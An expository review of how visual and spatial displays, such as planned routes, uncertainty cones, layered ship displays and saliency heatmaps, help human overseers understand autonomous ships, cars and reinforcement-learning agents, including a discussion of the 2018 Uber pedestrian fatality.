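# Visual and spatial explanations of autonomous system behaviour for human overseers

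## What overseers need to see, and what counts as a visual explanation

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person choosing each one. Many have an overseer, a person who approves, monitors, interrupts or reviews what the system does. Overseers usually look at pictures made from the system's computation rather than at the computation itself. These include boxes around detected objects, routes on a chart, coloured overlays and short clips of past behaviour. A visual explanation is a picture, animation or clip of this kind, made to help a person understand why a system acts as it does or what it will do. Research on visual explanations comes from robotics, machine learning and human factors (the study of how people work with machines), and the three fields use the same words in different senses.

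Suppose an officer is supervising a ship that steers itself, and another vessel is coming head-on. The collision-avoidance system plans a way round it and shows the officer a turn of 12 degrees to starboard on the radar screen, with the letters GW for "give way" and a track for the next eighteen minutes in three six-minute steps. This screen design comes from *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023). The officer can approve the turn or take over the ship, which is the choice experienced mariners faced in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026), a small study of explanations that compare manoeuvres.

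The drawn track shows the officer what the ship is about to do. It does not show whether the system has detected the fishing boat further off, whether it predicts that the oncoming vessel will hold its course, or whether slowing down would have worked just as well. Each of these questions needs a different picture, and the officer has limited time to read them.

### The overseer's three tasks

Overseers usually have the most time before anything irreversible happens when they approve a plan beforehand, though they may still have very little. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave people 60 seconds to accept or reject a recommended drone or other uncrewed vehicle for a mission. The ship planner that Jose and colleagues used recalculates every five seconds, which is too fast for people to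 read an explanation each time, so they ran the simulation forward to the point where the system would first leave its planned route and showed the explanation before that point.

Monitoring is harder because the system is already acting, the overseer has only seconds, and the picture competes with everything else that needs watching. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on research needs for military teams of people and AI, concludes that people cannot absorb long explanations when their workload is high. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more dependable the automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively.

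An investigator reviewing a near miss afterwards is not under time pressure and can replay it, slow it down and ask for more detail. The findings may help with the next voyage, but they come too late for this one. Experimenters have paid this task less attention. The studies in the 2022 review typically had people respond to proposals, supervise agents or simply monitor them, rather than review events afterwards.

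Researchers disagree about how much to show overseers at each point. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, recommend fuller information while people plan and concise cues while the system acts. The National Academies report a sharper disagreement. Some researchers want more real-time information because learning systems change faster than people can update their understanding of them. Others think people in demanding military settings will be too busy to use it, so explanations have to come in briefings and debriefings. The disagreement probably depends largely on the job each side has in mind, since an officer on a ship in open water can have several minutes to take in information, far longer than someone overseeing a car in traffic.

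European law turns part of this into a design requirement. The EU AI Act's article on human oversight, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design and supply them so that overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to spot anomalies; stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output; interpret that output correctly; disregard or reverse it; and intervene or bring the system to a safe stop. The article does not prescribe any kind of picture. As of December 2026 it does not yet apply. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the same amendment moves machinery into a section of Annex I where only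 a few of the Act's provisions apply, and the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into machinery law instead. Marine equipment, cars and aircraft were already in that section, so these requirements would apply to the officer's ship through maritime rules, if at all.

### Policy, reward and action value

Understanding some of the later pictures requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. A policy is the rule, often a trained neural network, that a system uses to pick an action in each situation. A reward is a number that the designers assign to what happens, such as a small positive number for each mile of progress and a large negative one for a collision. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward over time.

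The action value, or Q-value, is the total future reward the system expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where s is the situation, a is the action, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow, and E means the average over the ways things might go. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose that "turn to starboard" has a value of 8 and "hold course" a value of 3. The gap of 5 covers the whole stretch of sailing that the system expects after each choice, as well as the next few seconds. It is also only an estimate. A badly trained system can put the same 8 and 3 on the screen with the same apparent confidence.

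Many working systems choose actions without any training. The planner in the study by Jose and colleagues simulates a set of candidate changes of speed and course, scores each on seven costs (including collision risk and departure from the collision regulations), and takes the candidate with the lowest total. This procedure is also a policy. Its costs already have names that a navigator understands, so a display can report them directly, whereas a neural network has no such labelled parts, and anyone who draws a picture of its reasons has to estimate them.

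### Showing a state and explaining a choice

In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), the engineer Mica Endsley distinguishes transparency from explainability, although the word "transparency" often covers both. Transparency concerns the present and near future, and overseers use it in real time. Explainability is mainly retrospective and builds overseers' mental model, their understanding of how the system works. The National Academies make nearly the same distinction. On the officer's screen, the drawn track and marked vessels provide transparency, while an account of why the system chose to turn rather than slow down provides explainability.

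Endsley's distinction rests on her earlier idea of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. The National Academies quote the 1988 definition, which divides this into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. An officer who sees the other vessel has reached the first level. Recognising a head-on encounter requires the second, and foreseeing that the ships will pass too close requires the third.

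Timing does not perfectly separate transparency from explanation. Jose and colleagues give reasons before the ship turns, and the National Academies acknowledge in a footnote that an explanation can come with a decision or even before it. It is safer to classify displays by their content. A display that reports what the system has detected, predicted or planned is a transparency display, whether or not it gives reasons. It also explains a choice only when it gives information about why the system made that choice.

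In a spatial explanation, position on the display represents position in the world, as when a route on a chart shows where a ship will go. A visual explanation need not be spatial. The interface that Gegoff and colleagues built has examples of both. A tactical map shows two vehicles, their paths to a search area and hazard symbols, and a hazard counts only if it lies on a vehicle's path. Beside the map, bar graphs compare the vehicles on travel time, fuel and how easily others could discover them. The bars' positions on the screen don't correspond to anything in the world. Software agents, such as those that book travel or edit files, mostly have no map on which to show their actions, so the bar graph is the more likely model for explaining them.

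### Levels of transparency and stages of processing

Two schemes recur throughout this research. The first is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory built on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), Level 1 gives the operator the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the system took into account. Level 3 covers the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty of these projections.

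The SAT levels describe what the display contains, while Endsley's describe what the person has understood, which even a full display can't guarantee. Endsley's levels also build on one another, but the SAT levels need not. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator short of time may do well enough with the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning.

The other scheme is organised by stages of information processing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed four classes of function to help designers decide what to automate and how far: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Van de Merwe and colleagues used these classes to decide what to display, in reverse order. The supervisor first sees the decision, which is the 12-degree turn. A further layer shows the analysis, colouring the vessel on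 a collision course red and another relevant vessel orange. The fullest layer adds the raw data, with a marker on every target and the condition of the sensors. Action implementation has no layer because at that stage the system only carries out the decision.

The kinds of picture in the coming sections fit the two schemes roughly as follows.

| Picture | Question for the overseer | Processing stage | SAT level |
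|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on detected objects | What has the system picked up? | Information acquisition | 1 |
| Predicted paths of others | Where does it expect them to go? | Information analysis | 3 |
| Planned route | What is it about to do? | Decision selection | 1 |
| Heatmap, an overlay colouring image regions by estimated influence | Which parts of the image influenced the action? | Information analysis | 2 |
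| Comparison with an alternative action | Why this and not that? | Decision selection | 2 |
| Selected clips of behaviour | How does it behave in general? | Decision selection, across many situations | No good fit |
| Collision check on a plan | Will the planned movement hit anything? | Decision selection | 3 |
| Goals and steps of a software agent | What is it trying to get done, and how? | Decision selection | 1 |

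Several of these placements are judgement calls. Selected clips are hard to place because both schemes describe a single situation, while the clips are meant to convey a general pattern. Chen and colleagues put planned actions at Level 1, but Li and colleagues, who also use three levels of transparency, put them at Level 3. The 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues cites earlier reviewers who found that research teams also interpreted the SAT levels differently in their experiments. When two studies both report a benefit from "Level 3", it is worth checking what each showed on the screen.

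### Understanding, prediction, trust and reliance

Whether the picture helped the officer depends on what researchers measure, and studies often conflate four outcomes. Understanding is correctly grasping why the system acts as it does. Prediction is the ability to say what it will do next. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to count on the system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice or leaving it to carry on.

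Any of these can occur without the others. An officer who has watched a hundred starboard turns can predict the next one without knowing what triggers it. A wary officer may rely on the system without trusting it much, approving a manoeuvre because there is no time to check it.

Reliance is good or bad depending on whether the system was right. Chen and colleagues classify it using terms from signal detection theory. Accepting a sound proposal is a hit, and overriding it is a miss. Accepting a faulty proposal is a false alarm, and overriding it with a sound plan is a correct rejection. If the overseer replaces a faulty proposal with another faulty plan, Chen and colleagues count that simply as an error. An acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the overseer's decisions were right. If 90 of 100 proposed manoeuvres are sound and the officer approves all 100, the officer has made the right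 call 90 times but has stopped none of the ten faulty ones.

Chen and colleagues state that trust should not always rise with transparency. A display that shows a system to be unreliable should lower trust in it. Yet the National Academies cite experiments in which explanations encouraged over-reliance even when they contained no meaningful new information, so a higher trust score is not by itself evidence that a visual explanation is good.

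Gegoff and colleagues used a better measure. They asked participants to judge both whether the system's information was accurate and whether to take its advice, and counted a hit only when both answers were right. Accepting good advice without noticing the faulty figures behind it did not count. Overseers' stated preferences are a weaker guide. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) found that participants preferred the display layers meant to help them see what would happen next, but adding layers did not raise situation awareness across all its levels. The researchers also observed a drift towards passive decision-making.

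## Displays of what the system detects, predicts and plans

A transparency display mostly redraws what the system has already computed in order to move, at a size and pace a person can follow. This makes it cheap to build, but it also means that the display reproduces the system's mistakes about its surroundings, and these look as certain on screen as everything else.

### From sensor readings to a drawn scene

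Many self-steering ships and cars divide the work into perception, prediction and planning, with each stage passing its results to the next. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, describe the perception stage on an autonomous ship. Software combines data from cameras, laser scanners (lidar), sound detectors, weather instruments, satellite navigation and the identification signals that ships broadcast into one estimate of where the ship is and what is around it.

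A detector produces a list of objects from the fused readings. Each entry has a position, a size, a class such as "fishing vessel" or "cyclist", and usually a confidence score between 0 and 1. A tracker matches each entry to the same object's entry from a moment earlier to calculate the object's speed and direction. The display software converts positions into chart or screen coordinates and puts a box or symbol at each one. It normally leaves out entries below a confidence cut-off, because waves and reflections would otherwise clutter the picture. Whoever sets the cut-off therefore decides which detected objects the overseer can see. If the planner uses a lower cut-off than the display, the ship may turn away from something that isn't on the screen.

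Prediction comes next. The simplest method assumes that every object holds its course and speed, so that its position after time t is

p(t) = p₀ + vt,

where p₀ is where it is now and v is its velocity. Navigators care most about the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance that will separate two ships if nobody does anything. If r is the other ship's position relative to one's own, and w is its relative velocity, the closest approach comes at t* = −(r·w)/|w|², and the distance is then |r + wt*|. Take two ships 4 nautical miles apart, each making 10 knots on opposite courses, on lines 0.2 miles apart. They close at 20 knots and pass after 12 minutes at a distance of 0.2 miles. When the display that van de Merwe and colleagues designed colours a ship red, it is reporting the result of a calculation like this one, in which the predicted distance came out below the permitted minimum.

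The planned path is the easiest part to draw because the planner has to produce it anyway. Jose and colleagues draw it as a row of white dots spaced further apart at higher speeds, so an officer can see where the ship will slow down. Each of the other vessels has its own colour, and dots in that colour mark where the system predicts the vessel will be. Van de Merwe and colleagues add a mark around the officer's own ship to show where it has room to manoeuvre in the next six minutes.

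All these lines look more certain than they are. In the example above, suppose the estimate of the other ship's course could be off by 3 degrees either way. That ship covers 2 miles in 12 minutes, so the error could put it about a tenth of a mile to either side, and the passing distance could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3 miles. A single line hides this range, but a cone that widens with time shows it. The cone covers only the errors its designers modelled, so it can widen for a ship with an unsteady course, but a ship missing from the system's list of objects has no cone. Jose and colleagues handle the uncertainty differently, by stopping their forward simulation at a time limit beyond which the predicted positions become less reliable.

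### When one network does the steering

Some driving systems, called end-to-end systems, use a single neural network to turn camera images into steering and speed, without separate stages for detection, prediction and planning. They don't produce a separate list of objects for a display to draw, so developers who want to show what the system detects have to add an output for it.

After the network processes an image, one part of it turns the resulting internal numbers into an action. An added part turns the same numbers into a scene with boxes and lanes, and developers train it on images in which people have already labelled the objects. The two parts share only their input, so the display can show things that don't affect the action. For example, forty of the numbers might vary with the presence of a pedestrian. The added part uses those forty to draw the pedestrian in the right place, but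 if the action part gives them no weight in this situation, the car will drive straight on towards someone who is plainly visible on the display. The action part may also react to a shadow that the display has no symbol for, so that the car brakes while the display shows an empty road.

Developers can link the display more closely to the vehicle's actions by making the planner work from the decoded scene. They can also test the link directly by altering the internal numbers behind a drawn pedestrian and checking whether the steering changes. An accurate drawing is not evidence of the link, because the added output can be highly accurate without influencing the steering.

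A driver can't tell from the screen which kind of system is behind it. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the manual page for its driver-assistance system, explains that cameras on all sides build a model of the area around the car, and that an onboard computer runs neural networks and makes decisions. Tesla says that while the system is engaged, the driver's display shows the roadway and detected objects, including vehicles, pedestrians, kerbs and cyclists. Neither description makes clear whether the steering depends on the objects drawn. Not Tesla App's *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, an enthusiast site's guide to earlier beta versions, states that the drawings do not correspond one-to-one with what the car can detect and use for decisions, though Tesla keeps the two closely coupled. This account is second-hand and "closely" is vague, but the relevant thing to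 know about any such display is how well it matches what the system uses to make decisions.

### Layered displays on ships

Van de Merwe and colleagues designed their layers of decision, analysis and raw data because they expected that showing everything at once would overload a supervisor, while showing too little would hide the system's reasoning. For an experiment on this question, a navy-certified navigator built 70 traffic situations on a desktop simulator, varying the type of encounter, which ship had to give way, how much other traffic there was, and whether obstacles limited the ship's room to turn. Two independent navigators spent a day and a half checking that the situations were realistic. Two navigators also reviewed the display, talking through how they thought the system would resolve five of the encounters.

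Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports an experiment on transparency and traffic complexity with 34 navigators acting as supervisors. It found effects on situation awareness and task performance but none on mental workload. The thesis takes this as support for giving supervisors insight into the system's reasoning. The workload result is more surprising, since overload was the reason for having layers. It is mildly encouraging for designers, though an experiment with 34 people can easily miss a modest increase.

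The researchers left weather and technical failures out of the traffic situations they prepared for the navigators. The benefit was therefore shown only for people supervising a system whose sensors work. An officer who relies on the display more because it has been clear and correct may be less prepared when a sensor fails.

Madsen and colleagues, a team that includes van de Merwe, got more mixed results. Situation awareness improved unevenly, and participants drifted towards passive decision-making. The team built their layers from labels, diagrams and simulations, and tested them in a ship simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. They measured awareness with Endsley's global assessment technique, in which the experimenter freezes the simulation and asks questions at each of her three levels of situation awareness. One possible reason for the drift is that an officer who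 can watch a simulation of the system's plan has less need to work out their own.

Measuring awareness is also a problem here, because a navigator can answer many of the experimenter's questions by remembering the display's labels. Those answers count as good awareness of the traffic when the labels are right, but a navigator who relies on wrong labels will give wrong answers confidently. A high score from a session with a faultless display therefore doesn't show whether the navigator understood the traffic or only read the screen attentively.

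*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) reports a survey of 66 seafarers and nautical students, who saw collision scenarios first without an assistant and then with one that displayed its recommended action and the importance of speed and rudder. In their open answers, participants worried about faulty sensors, false or jammed GPS signals, and junior officers who would stop thinking for themselves. Most disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do, but it always recommended the correct action and most had already chosen sensibly, so there was little for it to change.

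### A car's path, other people's paths, and doubt

Researchers have tried more kinds of display in cars than on ships, usually with passengers or drivers who watch a simulated ride. Colley, Jansen and colleagues review this work and add their own study in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026). In a 2022 experiment from the same group, showing the car's planned path raised trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users raised cognitive load. Two 2023 studies in real vehicles, by Flohr and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, supported showing detected objects and the planned path. In a 2021 experiment, an overlay that coloured the scene by type of object improved situation awareness but did not change trust or cognitive load.

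Other road users' predicted paths are tiring to watch because a busy junction may have fifteen of them, while the car has only one. Yet an overseer would want to catch a wrong prediction about another road user. One compromise is to draw only the paths that come near the car's own, much as van de Merwe and colleagues colour only the two ships that matter to the manoeuvre. This works well when the predictions are right, but it can hide a wrong one. If the system wrongly expects a pedestrian to stand still, it predicts no path near the car's, so the display omits the track that the overseer most needs to see.

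More information also does not reliably change what drivers do. In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues (2025) showed 206 licensed drivers still images of a ride, with either a minimal display like a satellite navigator's or a full one showing everything the car was processing and what it would do next. In one scenario, another car cut in dangerously on a motorway. In the other, the autonomous car slowed down on an empty suburban street for no visible reason before a school came into view. After each scene, people chose what to do, from letting the car carry on to taking over. The type of road strongly affected how people moved between relaxing, watching and taking over, but the amount of information made no significant difference on either road.

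Oddly, the motorway figures point in opposite directions depending on how closely people had been watching the road. Among those who had been watching closely, 33% chose to take over with the full display when the other car cut in, compared with 52% with the minimal one. Among those who had been leaving the driving to the car, 34% chose to take over with the full display and 20% with the minimal one. The overall test doesn't support the idea that detail reassures vigilant people and alerts complacent ones, and the choices were hypothetical, but the idea would be worth testing properly.

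Colley and colleagues compare two 2013 experiments that found opposite effects of displaying uncertainty on drivers' trust in automation. Beller and colleagues found that a simple symbol with human features, which showed when the automation was uncertain, raised both situation awareness and trust. Helldin and colleagues used abstract bars and found that drivers trusted the automation less but took control sooner.

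The symbols differed between the studies, and the drivers and roads may have too, so we can't clearly tell which result about trust is right. That is also the wrong question to settle, since trust should fall when the system is struggling and rise when it is working well. A questionnaire that averages trust over a whole drive can give a higher or lower score depending on how often the system struggled. Helldin and colleagues' result looks more useful for oversight because it includes drivers' behaviour, and earlier takeovers are useful if they happen when the automation is in trouble.

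A bar on the dashboard shows that the car's system is uncertain, but not about what. Colley and colleagues note that abstract symbols can obscure the source of uncertainty in this way. Overlays can mark the uncertain object directly, for instance by tinting a cyclist that the system detects poorly. Kunze and colleagues (2018) found that hue was particularly effective for conveying urgency in such overlays.

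### Tuning a display to its viewers' ratings

Designers have begun to use algorithms to choose which of the many display elements to show. Colley and colleagues' study tested this approach with 74 people over three days. The display had 16 settings. Some turned elements on or off, such as other road users' predicted paths or cars hidden behind buildings, and the rest controlled size and transparency. Participants in the optimised groups watched a 33-second simulated ride and rated the display on trust, predictability, perceived safety, cognitive load, acceptance and appearance. An optimiser then changed the settings, and they watched and rated again, ten or fifteen times in all. Other participants had a design averaged from eight experts' designs, a design they had made themselves, or no display.

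The optimiser used multi-objective Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the ratings collected so far and uses it to choose the next design to try. It favours designs whose predicted ratings are good or still uncertain. Since no single design is likely to be best on every rating, the method looks for designs where one rating can't improve without another getting worse.

On days two and three, every participant watched and rated one three-minute ride a day. For some, the display stayed as it had been on day one, while for others the optimiser kept adjusting it. The group whose display kept being adjusted gave higher ratings on every performance measure. This group rated usefulness at 6.29 out of 7 on average, against 4.93 for the group with the fixed display. Its trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 over the three days, and its cognitive load fell from 7.3 to 4.4 on a 20-point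 scale. Most of the fall in load came between the first two days, and Colley and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to novelty and repeated exposure. That seems right, because each later day brought only one new version of the display.

The optimiser in effect searched for the display settings that made trust and the other ratings as high as possible, without taking into account how reliable the car was. The simulated car followed a fixed route whatever the display looked like, so the increase in trust can't have been a response to better driving. The increase may have corrected unreasonable suspicion of the car, or it may have raised trust above the level the car's reliability justified. The ratings would look the same in both cases.

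Using an objective like this on a real car could hide faults from passengers. Suppose the car's predictions about other road users are erratic, and passengers rate the display poorly because they see the predictions jumping about. One of the switches turns those predictions off. The optimiser will use it to raise the ratings, and the passengers will lose their best evidence that the car has a problem. Nothing suggests that this happened in the study, but the method would not prevent it.

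Colley and colleagues have a case for giving comfort and acceptance more weight than distraction, because they designed the display for a highly automated car whose passengers may read or sleep. People who distrust such cars may never use them, and the researchers cite a 2014 survey in which 75% of respondents were at least slightly concerned about failures in unexpected situations. They also argue that one design is unlikely to suit everybody, and that testing fixed designs one after another is slow and expensive. They acknowledge that excessive trust could lead people to stop monitoring and fall asleep. They also acknowledge that they did not measure actual safety, situation awareness or takeover performance, and say that later work should.

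This argument is reasonable for a passenger, who has no job to do, but it doesn't apply to an overseer, who has to stop trusting the system at the right moment. An optimiser for overseers would need to include some rides in which the car gets the scene wrong. It could then score each design by how often people intervene in the faulty rides minus how often they intervene in the sound ones. A display can't raise that score just by making everyone feel better.

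### Objects that the system misses or mislabels

The hard case for any transparency display is an object that the system has failed to detect. The display shows no box, predicted track or cone for the object, and the planned path runs through its position as if the road were clear. A mislabelled object is a little better because it at least appears on the screen, but the wrong label may be falsely reassuring.

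The best-known example is from the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, notes in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the road was dry and had street lighting. An operator was in the driver's seat.

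The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, as Smart Cities Dive reported from the investigation, but it did not predict that she would cross, and its label for her kept changing, including to "vehicle" and "other". *Blind Spot*, a later summary of the findings, explains that these changes mattered because each one reset the tracking, and with it the record of her movement towards the car's lane. Streetsblog SF (2019) quotes the board as saying that "the system was unable to correctly predict the path of the detected object".

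By 1.5 seconds before impact, the woman was partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to swerve around her, having classified her as a stationary obstacle. Moments later it reclassified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan. According to *Blind Spot*, Uber had disabled the emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically, so the car began to slow only gently. The alert reached the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact, in which time a car at 40 miles per hour travels about 3.6 metres.

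Accounts of what the operator was looking at changed during the investigation. An early NTSB report describes video of her glancing down several times before the crash, and records her statement that she had been monitoring the system's interface. Fortune (2019) later reported that she had been watching a video on a mobile device. In both accounts, she was looking away from a lit road on which a person was crossing. The first account, had it been true, would have been worse news for designers because the display itself would have drawn her eyes from the road.

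A display of everything the system registered would have shown a box around Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, but an operator could easily have read that box as a sign that the car had noticed her and would deal with it. The fault was in her predicted track, which was missing or wrong, and the operator could have seen this only by comparing the screen with Herzberg herself as she walked across the road. The flickering label would have been another clue. Smoothing the labels to steady the picture would have removed it, while showing how long the system had been tracking each object would have made it easier to spot. The operator would still have had to notice the clue, look up, understand and brake, all within about five seconds. Changing the software was the surer remedy. Fortune reports that Uber told the investigators its revised system would have identified Herzberg and started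 braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

Current makers still warn about both kinds of failure. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that the system may fail to detect objects because a camera is blocked or because of its angle or coverage. Tesla also says drivers may need to intervene when there is debris in the road, or when they meet rare objects such as ramps or open doors protruding from other vehicles. Not a Tesla App describes a beta version with a partial solution for objects that the car detects but can't identify. The display shows a generic pile of debris, whatever the object's real shape. This is useful because it tells the driver that something is there without misidentifying it. At Tempe, though, the system already had the label "other", and a picture of debris doesn't suggest that the object might move into the road.

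When the car fails to detect an object, a display can at most show which areas the sensors do not cover. A blank patch of screen can mean either that the sensors covered the area and found nothing or that they never covered it. Shading the uncovered areas would remove this ambiguity. Existing designs do part of this: Van de Merwe and colleagues' fullest layer reports the condition of the sensors, and one of the 16 settings in Colley and colleagues' study marks the area about which the car receives information by radio from other vehicles and the roadside. Neither helps when a working camera has a trailer in full view and the detector misses it.

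To notice objects the system has missed, the overseer needs a view that does not depend on the detector. In a car, that view is through the windscreen, and Tesla requires drivers to keep watching the road. For a supervisor in a shore control centre, the nearest equivalent is the raw sensor picture underneath the system's marks, such as a live camera feed or the radar screen on which van de Merwe and colleagues draw their layers. On that screen, the system puts a green circle around every ship it has identified. If the radar has picked up a ship that the system missed, the ship could still appear as an echo without a circle, but the supervisor has to be looking for echoes as well as circles to notice it.

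## Heatmaps of the parts of an image that influence an action

End-to-end driving systems have no list of objects to draw, so developers can show what such a system responds to by colouring the camera image. A heatmap, also called a saliency map, is an overlay that colours each region of an image by its estimated influence on the system's action, meaning how much the action would change if that region changed. A bright patch over an oncoming vessel means that the ship's turn depended on the pixels there. It does not show whether the system recognised those pixels as a vessel, or what it would have done without them.

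*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 32 works that make heatmaps for systems trained by reinforcement learning, and most of the experiments used Atari video games from the 1980s or earlier. Ten of the works make the heatmaps by altering the image and observing how the output changes, seven by using gradients, and fifteen by reading the network's attention weights.

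### Blurring the image one patch at a time

The most direct method, called perturbation, is to alter a region of the image and measure how much the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) applied this to game-playing agents whose only input is the screen. It blurred each region, which removes detail and adds little. Earlier methods for image classifiers covered the region with a grey square, but the network may react to the square's edges and colour. Blurring the ball in Pong spreads out its pixels and makes the agent less certain where the ball is.

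For an image I and a pixel in row i and column j, the altered image is

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M.

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole image, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. M is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that is highest at the chosen pixel and falls towards 0 around it. The result is close to the blurred copy where M is near 1 and close to the original where M is near 0.

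The network then processes both images. For each image it produces one raw number per action, which a final step converts into probabilities. The region's score is half the squared change in these raw numbers:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

where π(I) is the list of raw numbers for the original image and π(I′) the list for the altered one. Greydanus and colleagues found that raw numbers gave sharper maps than probabilities. They scored every fifth pixel in each direction, which for an image of 80 by 80 pixels means 256 altered copies, and laid the result over the game in blue.

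Their agents also estimate the value V of each situation, the future reward they expect from it. This estimate gets a separate map, in red, from the same calculation:

S_V(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))².

The two maps can highlight different parts of the image. In Space Invaders, the blue map highlighted the alien that the agent was about to aim at, while the red map was still bright around an alien the agent had just shot. An overseer who wants to know why a system is taking a particular action needs the blue map. The red map could be bright around a storm on the horizon that lowers the expected reward of every course equally and so doesn't affect the choice between them.

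Suppose a ship's network chooses between three actions, and we blur two regions of its camera image in turn. One contains an oncoming vessel, and the other contains a buoy that marks shallow water to port.

| Image | Starboard | Hold course | Port | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 0 | |
| Vessel blurred | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Buoy blurred | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

Blurring the vessel lowers "starboard" by 2 and raises "hold course" by 1, so the score is ½(2² + 1²) = 2.5, and the ship would hold its course. Blurring the buoy changes only "port", by 2.5, so the score is ½ × 2.5², or about 3.1. The buoy therefore appears brighter than the vessel, although the ship turns to starboard with or without it. The buoy explains well why the ship did not turn to port, but the officer cannot tell from the colour that this is what it explains.

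Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, found the same fault in heatmaps of chess positions, which highlighted pieces that had nothing to do with the move. Their remedy, SARFA, converts the action values into shares that add up to 1. It then measures two things when a region changes: the drop Δp in the chosen action's share, and the shift D in how the other actions compare with one another. The score combines them as

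S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), with K = 1/(1 + D),

which is low if the chosen action hardly suffers or if the disturbance falls mainly on the others. If we treat the numbers in the table as action values, the vessel now scores 0.73 and the buoy 0.37, which is the order an officer would expect.

SARFA doesn't account for an agent's memory. The agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied remember earlier frames, but the researchers' heatmap method blurs only the current one. Their Pong agent won more than 95% of its games, often with a shot that its opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, the researchers thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high. The heatmap was bright over the agent's own paddle and dark over the ball, so they concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that works because the game is completely predictable. They may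 be right, but an agent that remembers the ball's path could also ignore a blur in one frame, and the map would look the same. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed explanations of this kind and found that many were unfalsifiable.

### Gradients, relevance and attention

Running a network hundreds of times for each image is slow. Gradient methods need a single backward pass through the network, which calculates how steeply the output rises or falls as each pixel changes. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write the idea as a straight-line approximation around the current image:

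Q(s, a) ≈ w·s + b, with w = ∂Q/∂s.

The list w has one slope for each pixel, and the heatmap shows the size of these slopes. The slopes describe only the effects of tiny changes. If a network already detects a ship with high confidence, making one of the ship's pixels slightly brighter may barely affect its output, so the slope there is close to zero, even though erasing the ship would change the action. Greydanus and colleagues add that a network may be most sensitive to changes that don't look like anything a camera could record. Saulières explains that Grad-CAM, a popular variant, uses the coarse feature maps that an image network builds internally instead of single pixels. It weights each map by its gradient for the chosen action, adds the maps up and keeps the positive part.

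Relevance propagation also works backwards, but it divides up the output. If two units contributed 7 and 3 to an action's score of 10, the method assigns them those amounts, then divides each amount among that unit's inputs in the same way until the whole 10 has reached the pixels. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this method to track what agents respond to throughout training. According to its review, earlier researchers typically made a few maps of one agent and interpreted them by eye.

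An attention layer gives each part of the input a weight that determines how much of it goes into the next calculation. Developers can draw these weights over the image as a heatmap, with almost no extra computation because the network already calculates them. A large weight shows that information from that part of the image went into the next calculation, but later layers may not use it, so a heatmap can highlight a pedestrian who had no effect on a car's steering.

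Anyone who can run a system and read its outputs can make a heatmap by perturbation, so an outside inspector could use this method on a product whose maker keeps the network secret. The other methods need access to the network's internals.

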